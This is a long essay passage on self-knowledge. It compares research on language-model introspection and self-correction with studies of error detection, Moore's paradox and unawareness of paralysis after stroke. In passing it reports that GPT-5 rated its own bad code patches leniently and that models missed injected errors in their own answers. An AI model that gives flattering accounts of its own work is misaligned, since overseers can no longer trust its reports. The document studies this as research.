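By the definition's standard of equal computation, it is doubtful that Llama was introspecting in Binder's experiment. Anyone who can run Llama can find the second character of its answer by running it once, which should take about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it. But Song, Lederman and colleagues themselves cite the result as evidence of privileged access. Whether it shows introspection depends on whether the outsider may use a copy of the model or has only its past behaviour as evidence.

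### Can a model's inner state reveal whether it will be right?

A model might have private information about its chances of success even if it never reports that information. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such information by training simple classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a question would be right. One classifier used the model's own internal activity as it read the question, before it answered. Others used the activity of a different model reading the same question.

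The main experiments tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full sets, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's activity did. Gemma-2-9B's activity had a small advantage on factual questions, but it also predicted other models' success well, so Gemma probably represented the questions better.

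Ashuach and colleagues found that any two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so signs that one model was about to fail were usually signs that the other would too. They therefore retested the classifiers on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now had a small but consistent advantage. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on two of the factual sets and less reliable on the third. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

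Their explanation is plausible. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it happened to retain from training, which another model's activity cannot fully reveal, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely visible in the problem. However, testing on disagreements exaggerates the advantage, because anything the outside classifier had learned from the other model's own chances of success misled it in those cases. Ashuach and colleagues also did not include near-twins, which might have retained much the same facts.

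For self-knowledge, the larger gap is between information in a model's activity and information the model can use. In this experiment the researchers used a classifier to read the activity, and the model itself reported nothing. Yuan and colleagues' classifier for faulty reasoning has the same limit. They also did not compare it with a classifier that read another model's activity, so they did not test whether the information was private to the model.

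### A score for something the model cannot see

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged access more strictly. Under its definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably recover it, because its internal states encode it, but an outsider who knows only the model's input and output cannot.

Aoki and colleagues copied a method from neuroscience in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a particular pattern in their brain activity. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and get the highest score it could. After each of 50 repetitions, a classifier rated the model's activity on, for example, how emotionally positive it was, and the model received a score from 0 to 100 without being told what it measured. More positive activity earned a higher score in one condition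 and a lower score in another, and in a third the scores were random.

Keeping the sentence fixed avoids a weakness of earlier work by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models saw labeled example sentences and then wrote a new one to match a label. If the examples with one label are all about kindness, a model can produce the right internal activity just by writing about kindness, and anyone reading the examples could tell what it was supposed to do.

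On sentences with a neutral tone, activity at the middle layer became more positive over the 50 turns in all three conditions, so most of the change was unrelated to the score. There were 120 comparisons, covering four models, three types of sentence, five network depths and two ways of measuring the outcome. The condition that rewarded an increase ended significantly higher than the one that rewarded a decrease in 45 of them, and all the effects were small. Nineteen of the 45 came from Qwen3-8B and six from the larger Qwen3-32B.

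Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so their forty-five significant results are too many to be chance alone, but the inconsistency makes it hard to believe in a general ability. The experiment also tests control, and a person may know that she is anxious but be unable to stop. As Aoki and colleagues acknowledge, a model that fails their test may still have the ability it was designed to find.

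### Injected concepts and reports that skip the inside

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested reports of inner states more directly. He added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could report the added concept. Models sometimes could. The conversation doesn't reveal which concept he chose, or that he added one at all, so even an exact copy of the model could not learn this from reading it. A correct report therefore fits the strict definition of privileged access better than Binder's second characters do.

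However, an injected concept does not fit the surrounding text. A model could have a mechanism that responds to such anomalies and still be unable to report the states that arise in it naturally.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested reports of both kinds of state, using very simple states that have an exact true value. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned a small Llama model to read a text and report how active a particular artificial neuron had been at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text.

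The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was reading. If the model was reporting the neuron, its report should have changed to match. The reports often did change for neurons in the early layers, close to the point where the model gave its report, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, at any word but the last, the reports were no better than chance. The model had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from the text, which an outsider with the same training could also do. Tang and colleagues call this a causal bypass, because the report is accurate without depending on the neuron's activity. Accurate self-reports alone are therefore poor evidence of privileged access.

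Tang and colleagues largely removed the bypass by randomly replacing the neuron's value during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement. The reports then followed the changes much more closely and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of training. Some components of the network carried both natural and injected signals to the report, so the abilities to report injections and natural states may overlap, at least in models trained this way.

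This experiment includes no second model, and Tang and colleagues see no sensible way to run the cross-model test on it. They say the experiment neither supports nor refutes privileged access in models without such training. But if a model's report follows a random value that researchers have secretly inserted, the model must be getting that value from inside, since the text does not contain it.

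### Explaining mistakes from inside and outside

Neurons and second characters have little to do with the errors models make in their answers, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, including mistakes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, gave the wrong range for the random numbers the code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

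Researchers trained models on thousands of cases to say whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour. Training made Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model considerably better at this, even on a different kind of conversation from those in training. But neither clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. Opus did no better when the researchers also gave it tools for reading a model's internal activity, so either the activity did not contain the cause of the behaviour or the tools could not extract it.

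Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on cases about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Unlike Song's grammar experiment, this one included training, and the two models came from different families, which should have given each an advantage in predicting itself. The result is therefore good evidence that these two models had no useful private information about what drove their behaviour, although both are small and larger models might differ.

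Even if a model has such information, it may not help with its errors. A model needs only arithmetic to correct the statement in its conversation that 1 + 1 is 3, and GPT-5 needed only the code to see that its own patches were bad. In both cases the model did worse with its own text than with others', even though it had everything an outsider would need, so private access to its internal states would have added nothing essential.

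Private information could matter more when a model misremembers a fact, because Ashuach and colleagues found a trace of it in such cases. But a model's activity can contain a signal that its recall is failing even when it gives the wrong answer, and the model may then leave that answer uncorrected. Conversely, a model with no privileged access could be an excellent critic of its own work if it read that work as it reads a user's. Some reasoning models already come close to this on planted errors.

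Researchers could test the two abilities together on factual questions where a model's activity predicts that it will be wrong but the activity of a nearly identical model does not. They would ask the model to check its wrong answer, presented once as its own and once as a user's. If it caught more errors when the answers were presented as a user's, it would have a blind spot on questions where it had private evidence of its mistake.

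## Could one faculty miss its owner's errors while treating self and others alike?

Somebody who judges her own work and other people's by the same standards can still find fewer of the errors in her own. She may already have removed the errors she can see, or she may be checking her work against the same evidence that misled her. She also cannot logically hold a belief while recognising it as false. Finally, an onlooker may have better evidence about her than she has. If the third-person advantage usually arises in these ways, Carruthers needs no special rule about the mindreading faculty's owner to explain it.

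### Errors that have already passed a check

Suppose Anna writes a document with 100 errors. Fifty are easy, such as misspellings, and she catches them whenever she checks. The other fifty are hard, such as dates she misremembers, and she has a 20% chance of catching each one whenever she checks. On her first check, she removes the 50 easy errors and 10 of the hard ones. When she checks again, she catches 8 of the remaining 40, or 20%. A colleague then gives her a draft he has not checked, with the same mix of 100 errors, and she catches 60. She seems three times as good at finding his errors as her own, although she used the same skill and care on both.

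The gap depends on how much the errors differ in difficulty. Let m be the average chance of catching an error in one check, and v the variance of that chance across errors (a measure of how widely it is spread). Then:

> share caught in a second check = m − v ÷ (1 − m)

In Anna's document m is 0.6 and v is 0.16, so the share is 0.6 − 0.16 ÷ 0.4 = 0.2. If all her errors were equally hard to catch, v would be zero and she would catch the same share on her second check as on her first. The formula assumes the second check is a fresh attempt, so if Anna tends to repeat her first misreading, she will catch fewer than 8.

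Her advantage with the colleague's work may vanish if he has checked it too. If the same errors are hard for everybody, his checked draft also contains 40 hard errors, and she catches 8. But if the errors he finds hard are unrelated to the ones she finds hard, about half of his remaining errors are easy for her, and she catches 24 of the 40. So in finished work, selection produces a third-person advantage only to the extent that people find different things hard. This is a good reason to have a colleague with different training read a document.

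People mostly write down answers that seem right to them, so selection starts before any deliberate check. This may be why Tsui's small language models caught so few of their own uncorrected errors, even when the errors were presented as a user's.

However, selection cannot explain why models correct an injected error in a user's message but not the same error in their own answer. The experimenter wrote the error, so it had not passed any check by the model, and it is equally difficult in both places. Selection also leaves much of Trouche and colleagues' result unexplained. Their participants rejected most of their own bad arguments when these were attributed to a stranger, even though they had already accepted them. Seeing the right answer labelled as their own must have helped.

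The choice of patients can also introduce a selection effect, because researchers recruit stroke patients for these studies who deny their own paralysis. Suppose stroke patients made mistakes about themselves and about others equally often, and independently. Those who were wrong about themselves would then be wrong about others only as often as stroke patients in general, so the recruited group would show a third-person advantage that the whole population lacked. In that case, as many patients should admit their own paralysis and deny other people's as do the reverse. Besharati's aware patients give little sign of this, since their median scores for the stand-in on film and for themselves were almost the same. But medians can hide a few individuals, and a better study would test every patient on a ward about both their own paralysis and other people's.

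### Checking an answer with the evidence behind it

People usually check an answer with the same eyes, memory and assumptions that produced it. Fleming and Daw (2017) model the consequences mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. In their model, a person has to say whether something is moving left or right. Left is coded as −1 and right as +1, and her noisy impression is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on the true value. She answers "right" if the number is above zero and "left" otherwise. If the curve's standard deviation is 1, the impression falls on the wrong side of zero 16% of the time, so she is correct 84% of the time.

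A judge then works out how likely her answer is to be correct. He knows her answer, has his own impression, and knows how reliable she is and how closely their impressions tend to agree. The judge could be another person or the same person a moment later, and Fleming and Daw use one formula for both. The main difference is the correlation between the two impressions, which they expect to be higher within one person than between two.

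Take a judge whose impression is independent of hers and equally good. Let s be his impression measured in the direction of her answer, so that it is positive when he agrees and negative when he disagrees. Bayes' rule gives:

> odds that the answer is correct = e<sup>2s</sup> × (0.841 ÷ 0.159)

The first factor is the probability of his impression s if her answer is correct, when s varies around +1, divided by its probability if her answer is wrong, when s varies around −1. The second factor is the ratio of her correct answers to her wrong ones, 84.1% to 15.9%, or about 5.3 to 1. He should conclude that she is wrong when the odds fall below 1, which happens when s is below −0.83. After a wrong answer, s varies around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so it falls below −0.83, and he catches the error, about 57% of the time. He also rejects about 3% of her correct answers.

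Now suppose that she judges the answer herself and reuses the impression behind it. Her answer followed the direction of that impression, so s is never negative. The impression already determined her answer, so the answer adds no information and the second factor drops out. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore e<sup>2s</sup>. These are never below 1, so her confidence never falls below 50% and she catches none of her errors. If the truth is left and her impression is +0.4, she answers "right" and is 69% confident. She can still tell that an answer is shaky, because impressions near zero leave her barely more than 50% confident.

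The table adds two intermediate cases, calculated with the same model and numbers. In the last row, she combines her first impression with a new one, which Fleming and Daw call postdecisional evidence.

| What the judge has | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Only the impression behind the answer | 0% |
| The answer and an impression correlated 0.5 with the first | 34% |
| The answer and an independent impression | 57% |
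| The first impression and a new, independent one | 67% |

A person who looks at a problem again does better than an onlooker, who has only one impression of it and the person's answer. Shared evidence therefore produces a third-person advantage only when people cannot or do not take a fresh look. This agrees with the memory studies, in which learners predicted their recall better after they had tried to remember.

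It also explains why people notice some of their errors at once. In simple tasks done at speed, the brain produces a distinctive electrical signal around the moment of a wrong response. A person who presses the wrong key in a hurry may have had good evidence for the right one, and that evidence now contradicts what she did. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025) tested 21 people on a hurried task, judging which of two fields contained more dots, and an unhurried one, judging which of two tones was higher. Both were set so that people would be right about 84% of the time. In the unhurried task, people who had answered wrongly still thought, on average, that they were more likely right than wrong. They had probably misheard the tones and had no better evidence to correct them. Davidson and colleagues did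 not ask for confidence ratings in the hurried task, so the experiment does not show how many more errors people noticed there.

Fleming and Daw's model also makes the unusual prediction that people should judge their chances of being right more accurately after answering than before. If someone's evidence for judging a decision differs from the evidence behind it, her own answer gives her a clue, just as it would give an onlooker one. Siedlecka and colleagues had asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who answered before rating their confidence were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who gave the rating first. Fleming and Daw made their prediction before they learned of this experiment. They had also predicted lower confidence after answering, and the difference was in that direction but not statistically significant.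 The result is evidence that people use their own behaviour to judge themselves, although those who answered first also had longer to think about the word.

Shared evidence may explain part of what happens in stroke patients, because a patient who judges her arm by the movement her brain predicted has no independent check on that prediction. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes two experiments consistent with this. In one, unaware patients looked at a realistic false hand that stayed still. They were more likely to report that it had moved when they had intended to move it than when they expected somebody else to. In the other, three blindfolded patients tried to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. Their lines came out somewhat oval, as if the paralysed hand were drawing too, so they were probably really trying to move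 it. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) suggests that such patients experience movement because the mechanism for correcting large mismatches between prediction and result has failed.

But a patient who looks at her motionless arm has new and very good evidence, so the model implies she should catch her mistake. Many patients do not. A fault in correcting mismatches would explain this, but it would be an added assumption, because the model's judge always uses the evidence he has.

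### False beliefs in the first person

Anna can say of a friend, "Richard believes that it is raining, and it is not." It would be absurd for her to say, "I believe that it is raining, and it is not," although the sentence is not a contradiction and could easily be true of her. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in the 1940s, and the puzzle of why they are absurd became known as Moore's paradox. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no meaningful use in the first-person present tense.

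Suppose that Anna believes "It is not raining, but I believe that it is." She then believes that it is not raining. If she also believes that it is raining, her beliefs contradict each other. If she does not, she is wrong about what she believes. So nobody can hold such a belief without either contradicting themselves or being wrong. As soon as Anna recognises that one of her beliefs is false, she has given it up.

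At any moment, therefore, Anna may know of dozens of false beliefs that other people hold and none that she holds herself. This would be true whether she had one mindreading faculty, a separate inner monitor, or perfect access to her own mind. If researchers asked people to list their own and their friends' current false beliefs, they would find an overwhelming third-person advantage, but it would not be evidence for any theory of self-knowledge.

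This explanation is certain but narrow. "I believed that it was raining, and it was not" makes sense, so logic does not stop a person from finding a mistake in an answer she gave a minute ago, or a language model from rejecting an earlier statement. People can also believe that some of their beliefs are false without knowing which. A person can coherently say that she is prone to bias, less clever than she would like, or paralysed in one arm, so Moore's paradox does not explain why people fail to say these things.

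A patient who recognises another person's delusion may be unable to recognise her own as false simply because she still believes it. If she did recognise it, she would no longer be deluded, and researchers would have no reason to class her as unaware. Asking patients to spot delusions in themselves and in others therefore builds an asymmetry into the test. Researchers still need to explain why the patient keeps the belief despite the evidence against it.

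Unlike beliefs, appearances can persist after a person has stopped trusting them. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a patient could say that her arm feels as if it is moving although she knows it is not. ED, an 88-year-old patient of Besharati's, came close to Moore's sentence when asked whether she could get out of bed without help. She replied, "No I can't, yet I think I can." By "I think" she may have meant a persisting impression, in which case her answer was coherent. She may instead have held both beliefs at once. The argument about Anna shows that such a person is inconsistent, but not that nobody is ever in that state, and brain damage might well produce it.

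### Having to discover that one is paralysed

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine proposed that paralysis produces no sensation of its own. A paralysed arm lying on a blanket need not feel different from an arm at rest, so the patient has to discover the paralysis by trying to move and noticing that nothing happens. A stroke can keep her from discovering it if it also removes feeling from the arm, draws her attention away from the left side of space and dulls her reasoning. An onlooker only has to see that the arm stays still. One faculty that treated everyone alike would then judge its owner less accurately because it had worse evidence about her.

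Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou report that several studies have weakened this explanation, because some patients have the sensory losses but know they are paralysed, while others don't have the losses but are unaware of their paralysis. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou likewise conclude that the theory did not survive later scrutiny. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* takes the middle position that loss of feeling may be necessary for unawareness but is not sufficient. Levine could accept that it is not sufficient, since he thought poor reasoning also played a part.

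A more direct objection is that the patient typically still claims her paralysed arm works when she can see it. Examiners often bring the arm to her right side, where it is visible to her, and ask her to move it. She then has roughly the evidence that an onlooker has, so a lack of evidence no longer explains her mistake.

Video replay offers another test, since it shows the patient what an observer saw. Fotopoulou and colleagues first tried it in 2009 with LM, a 76-year-old woman who had recently had a stroke. She claimed she could walk and clap her hands, and bringing her arm into view had not changed her mind. The researchers played her a 90-second film of herself answering questions about her paralysis. According to Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, she immediately said that she had not been very realistic and that the film had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis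 a month later.

Besharati treated two more patients in this way, and neither recovered as smoothly. ED first saw a film of herself 15 days after her stroke. On a questionnaire about her arm, on which 10 means complete unawareness, she scored 8 before watching and 4.5 afterwards. Five days later she was back at her earlier level, and a second viewing brought her score down to 1. The next day she scored 5. By day 41 her unawareness of her arm was gone, but she still said that she could walk. Besharati showed her films that included her left leg on days 41, 42 and 57. On day 58 she scored 0 for the arm and 1 for the leg, and her scores were the same on day 82.

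The other patient, FG, was a 70-year-old man who was still unaware of his weakness 89 days after his stroke. While watching one film of himself, he admitted that the weakness was "very bad". Afterwards he said that he could lift his leg, "but in the video the leg did not move". His ratings of what he could do with two hands improved gradually, and the change became statistically significant only when Besharati retested him on days 103 and 113. On a separate 23-question interview, his answers showing unawareness fell from 20 before the film to 8 two weeks after it.

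Levine's theory predicts some of this. LM changed her mind as soon as she saw the evidence. ED learned about her arm's paralysis from films of the arm and about her leg's only later, as she would if she had to discover each separately. Other treatment results also fit the theory. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports progressive recovery in studies that confronted patients with the difference between what they intended and what happened. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026) repeats this conclusion but relies on the same review, so it adds no separate evidence.

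ED's relapses are harder for the theory to explain. The day after her second viewing, when she again scored 5, she remembered the session and could describe how she had come to realise that she was paralysed, but she no longer fully accepted it. She also explained away weeks of failed attempts by saying that staff had put bars on her bed or that her chair was at fault. In his remark about the video, FG similarly accepted what it showed but did not draw the conclusion that anyone watching him would have drawn.

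These patients seem to have had enough evidence but given it too little weight. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, a study of 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, tested a version of this idea, in which patients give abnormal weights to their existing beliefs and new sensory information. This idea is compatible with a faculty that treats everyone alike, because a patient starts with a lifetime's confidence in her own arm and no particular opinion about a stranger's. That difference may also be why unaware patients did worse on Besharati's stories about "you". However, the weights must be very unequal if seeing that her arm never moves does not change a patient's mind.

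### What else the film changes

Three patients, none with a control condition, are weak evidence for any theory of why video replay works. Recovery without treatment is common. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou describe a study of 58 patients with right-hemisphere damage, in which 38% were unaware of their paralysis after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. LM may have been about to recover anyway. Chance recovery is a poorer explanation for FG, whose unawareness had been stable in three tests between days 72 and 89. It also does not easily explain why ED's score fell during each of her five sessions. But she answered the same questions shortly before and after each film, and may have learned which answers the examiner expected.

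A replay changes both the patient's viewpoint and the timing, and the timing could matter more if shared evidence is part of the problem. While she is trying to move, her expectation of movement competes with what she sees, but during a replay she has no such expectation. A mirror gives an outside view without the delay, and the three women whom the Ramachandrans tested denied their paralysis in front of one. That is some evidence that the outside view is not enough, but other researchers have found that mirrors help.

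Besharati proposes comparing mirrors with replays. A fuller experiment would add films from a camera on the patient's head, so that each patient saw her attempts to move from her own viewpoint and from outside, both live and later. If the delayed films worked equally well from both viewpoints, then no longer trying to move would have helped the patients, and the outside view would have contributed nothing.

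The films also upset people. LM became more depressed after seeing hers, while her other test results did not change. ED cried after several sessions, and the examiner comforted her and talked with her about the future. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive or negative emotion in stroke patients by means unrelated to their illness. According to Besharati's thesis, which reports the results for 11 unaware and 10 aware patients, negative emotion increased awareness of paralysis and positive emotion did not. The films might therefore raise awareness partly by upsetting people. Distress cannot be the whole explanation, because ED had to understand what the film showed before it could upset her. But distress could have strengthened the insight once she had it, and she might have relapsed partly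 because it faded.

Half an hour after watching the film of himself, FG watched one of another man with the same paralysis. He said at once that the man could not move, and he rated the man's abilities lower than his own. Because he watched the films so close together, the second could also have contributed to his later improvement. Patients with psychosis, too, gained insight from a film of an actor. We would not expect this from Levine's theory, because an actor's behaviour is not evidence about the patient.

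### The same error in two places

Experiments that inject identical errors into a model's own output and a user's message remove almost everything the four explanations rely on. The model has not already checked the error or produced it from its own mistaken evidence, and it can say that an earlier sentence was wrong without incoherence. It reads the same words with the same knowledge in both places. Yet the models Tsui tested corrected the error far more often in the user's message. GPT-5's lenient ratings of its own patches raise the same difficulty.

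That leaves the label that marks the speaker and the error's position in the conversation. A label could matter even to a judge who follows Fleming and Daw's formula, because the formula includes how reliable he thinks the decider is. The judge who catches 57% of errors believes, correctly, that the person is right 84% of the time. If he believed that she was right 99% of the time, he would need an impression below −2.3 to conclude that she was wrong, and would catch only about 10% of her errors. A judge who assumed that he was right 99% of the time and everybody else 84% would use one formula throughout and still overlook most of his own errors. The cause would be his opinion of himself, so he would no longer be treating himself and others alike.

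## What could make one faculty treat its owner differently from other people?

The same faculty could judge everyone but stop checking too soon when it judges its owner. It could also start from different evidence in her case, such as old facts about her abilities or a sensation that only she has. Most explanations of these two kinds come from research on stroke patients. Carruthers' explanation is of the first kind, but it comes from the theory of mindreading.

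### Two rules that cut the check short

Carruthers suggests that the mindreading faculty contains two rules of inference, which may be inborn or learned:

The faculty could infer that someone is in a mental state whenever they think they are, and that they are not in it whenever they think they are not.

The rules save effort in interpreting people. When Richard says that he is hungry and seems sincere, Anna can infer that he thinks he is hungry, and the first rule lets her conclude that he is, without considering whether he has misjudged his hunger. The rules are not specifically about Anna, but they have an odd effect when her faculty applies them to her.

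Suppose Richard says, "I'll finish the report tonight." Anna's faculty quickly infers from his wording, his tone and the context that he has decided to finish it. Its model of people also allows for lies and hidden motives. Carruthers expects the faculty to send a signal to slow down and look further if the evidence for this first reading is weak, if another reading has some support, or if a mistake would be serious. Anna may then wonder whether Richard only wants to please her, and she will be aware that she is interpreting him.

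Now suppose that Anna silently says the same sentence to herself. Her faculty again reaches a quick first reading, that she has decided to finish the report. This reading is itself a thought of Anna's about her own mind, so under the first rule, if she thinks she has decided, she has. Because the rule excludes mistakes, the faculty sends no signal and looks no further, even if the sentence expressed only a hope. The second rule has the same effect for states she thinks she lacks. If Anna thinks that she does not resent Richard, she concludes that she does not, and has no reason to examine how she has been treating him.

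Checking one's readings of others but not of oneself can produce a third-person advantage, though only if checking improves accuracy more than private evidence does. If Anna's first reading of Richard is right for 80 remarks out of 100, and she then rechecks the doubtful ones and corrects 10 mistakes, she reaches 90. Her inner speech and imagery might make her first reading of herself right 85 times, and without a check she stays at 85. If this private evidence made it right 95 times, she would still judge herself more accurately than she judges Richard.

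Carruthers infers the rules from what an efficient mindreading faculty would need, and from the widespread conviction that people cannot be wrong about their own current thoughts. He argues that people's accuracy about their own thoughts would not be enough to explain so strong a conviction. Vision is generally reliable too, yet philosophers have often doubted it, whereas he says none has doubted their knowledge of their own thoughts. This is a reasonable argument that some assumption is built in, but it does not show that the assumption stops people from checking. An experimenter could test that by playing people their own ambiguous remarks in a disguised voice. If Carruthers is right, they should consider more readings when they believe a stranger is speaking.

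### From thoughts to arms and answers

The rules cover mental states only. A patient who thinks that her arm is moving cannot use them to conclude that it is. She can use them to move from "I think that I believe my arm is moving" to "I believe my arm is moving", and that conclusion is true. Similarly, someone can use the rules to conclude that she finds her argument convincing, but not that the argument is good. The rules therefore do not explain why Trouche and colleagues' participants accepted their own bad arguments until they thought a stranger had written them.

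The rules are much more plausible for judgments, decisions and desires, which are Carruthers' examples, than for states such as seeing and knowing, which depend on the facts. If thinking that one sees one's arm move implied seeing it move, the arm would have to be moving, and if thinking that one knows the answer implied knowing it, the answer would have to be right. It would then be hard for people to find out that they had misremembered something, yet they quite often say, "I thought I knew that."

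In stroke patients, the rules apply to the intention to move. A patient who thinks she is trying to lift her arm will conclude that she is trying, and she is probably right. Her mistake is about whether the attempt led to movement, which the rules do not cover.

### A movement that only its owner expects

Frith's idea that the brain predicts how a movement will feel also applies to stroke patients. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou explain that awareness of movement depends mainly on this prediction. Healthy people correct small deviations from it without noticing them, and become aware of a deviation only when it passes a threshold. In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, Preston and Newport (2014) trained healthy people with unreliable visual feedback, which made them worse at noticing errors in their own movements. If a stroke raised the threshold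 far enough, a patient could take the expected movement for a real one. She has no such expectation about a stranger's arm, because her brain doesn't send commands to it.

Researchers disagree about which part fails. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients form no intention to move, so they don't expect movement or notice its absence. In one of his group's studies, a patient's chest muscles stayed slack when he tried to squeeze with the affected hand. But he could squeeze a little, so Anna Berti and colleagues questioned whether he had anosognosia. When they asked an unaware patient to reach with her paralysed arm, the neck muscle on that side tensed, as it would in someone preparing to reach. Heilman's proposal also does not explain why some patients say they have moved.

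On Berti's account, patients do form intentions, but the mechanism that compares prediction with sensation is damaged. The best evidence for the intentions is her group's drawing experiment, in which unaware patients drew straight lines with the healthy hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one, and the lines became oval. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, compared the three unaware patients with five aware ones and ten healthy people. Among the patients, only the unaware ones drew lines about as oval as those of healthy people who actually drew circles with the other hand. Imagining the circles had no clear effect in any group, so the unaware patients were doing more than imagining.

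This shows that the unaware patients planned movements, but not that the planning made them unaware. All the aware patients had lived with the paralysis for at least 25 days and may have learned not to try to move, so their awareness could explain the straight lines, as Garbarini and colleagues acknowledge. Jenkinson and colleagues found no difference between the groups in another test of planning. They showed eight unaware and ten aware patients pictures of a handle, half pink and half yellow, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. In both groups, the answers for the paralysed hand matched how patients actually grasped the handle with the good hand about 80% of the time.

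The false-hand experiment comes closer to testing whether intention causes the error. Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested four unaware and four aware patients, who believed that a realistic rubber hand was their own. The unaware patients claimed that the hand had moved mainly when they had intended to move it, and less often when they expected the experimenter to. The aware patients did not make the mistake in either condition. The hand was motionless in both conditions, so neither poor attention to the left nor a general inability to notice that something is wrong explains the difference. This is the nearest thing in stroke research to relabelling the author of an error, although the patients also tried to move in only one condition.

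The location of the brain damage also partly fits Berti's account. In *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, Berti and Pia (2005) report that denial of paralysis was associated with damage to areas that plan movements. They suggest that the network that controls an ability also monitors it, which would explain why a patient can deny her paralysis but admit that her memory is poor. But in the same year, Karnath and colleagues compared 14 patients who were unaware of their paralysis with 13 who were aware of it, and found that only the right posterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, was damaged more often in the unaware group.

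Motor prediction doesn't easily explain some changes in patients' awareness. If trying to move creates the illusion of movement, trying should make patients less aware of their paralysis. But three of Moro and colleagues' twelve unaware patients became more aware when they attempted an action. A man with a head injury tried to lift his paralysed limbs and exclaimed in surprise that they were not moving. In these patients, the comparison between predicted and actual movement must still have worked to some extent.

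The account also fails to explain the effect of Marcel's question about the examiner. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that answering it requires the same knowledge of the patient's own condition as answering the plain question. Some patients also admit more when asked whether the arm is ever "naughty" than when asked whether it is weak. A faulty comparison between prediction and sensation should not depend on the wording of a question.

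### Old facts about oneself

Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998 to explain unawareness of memory loss in Alzheimer's disease, and later researchers revised it. Bertrand and colleagues describe a version with separate memory stores. One, the Personal Database, holds general facts about oneself, such as "I have a good memory". Another holds knowledge of events in one's life, and a third holds general knowledge that people use to judge others. A comparator checks performance against expectation. When it stops detecting failures, or the Personal Database stops recording them, a patient keeps describing herself as she was before her memory declined.

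On this model, a patient who overestimates her score on a memory test is relying on an outdated estimate in her personal store. When she reads about a stranger who forgets appointments and repeats questions, she draws on general knowledge about dementia, which she acquired long ago and is still correct. The model fits the vignette studies and Duke and colleagues' finding that patients lowered their estimates after taking a test. It also implies that the lower estimates would not last.

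The idea of an outdated store also fits some stroke patients. House and Hodges described an 89-year-old woman six months after her stroke. Once they had demonstrated the paralysis, she rated the strength of her left elbow and hand at zero out of ten. She rated her left leg at two but still insisted that she could walk upstairs if only people would let her. An old belief about stairs seems to have survived alongside new, accurate beliefs about her limbs. But an outdated store does not explain why a patient says that her arm is moving now, because no stored fact describes the present moment.

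Separate stores alone would not count against a shared faculty. Carruthers claims that one faculty attributes attitudes to everyone, whereas these stores contain facts about abilities. If Anna uses the same reasoning on both sets of facts, she still knows her own abilities by inference, and she makes more mistakes about herself only because her information is older. The comparator is harder to reconcile with a shared faculty. If it monitors only its owner's performance, it is a mechanism for self-knowledge with no counterpart for other people, even though it monitors memory and movement, not beliefs and desires.

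Bertrand and colleagues argue for separate stores of facts about oneself and about others, citing brain-imaging studies in which several regions responded differently to oneself and to others, whether the task involved movement, ideas or emotions. Some of these regions belong to a network that Alzheimer's disease damages early. But a brain with one store would also need to keep track of whose facts were whose, so these different responses do not establish that there are two stores.

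A patient's response to a change in somebody else would be more informative. If her husband had a stroke after she fell ill and she went on describing him as a strong walker, she would have trouble updating what she knows about anyone. If she recognised his decline but not her own, that would favour separate stores of knowledge about herself and about others, or at least a comparator that works only on its owner.

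### Staying in one's own viewpoint

Stroke patients who were unaware of their paralysis did poorly on stories that required them to take somebody else's viewpoint, and Besharati and colleagues suggest that this weakness contributes to the unawareness. To correct a false impression of her own arm, a patient may have to set the impression aside and consider how she looks to other people, which she can't do if she can't leave her own viewpoint. This explanation doesn't require a special rule for the faculty's owner, because the same weakness also impairs her understanding of others.

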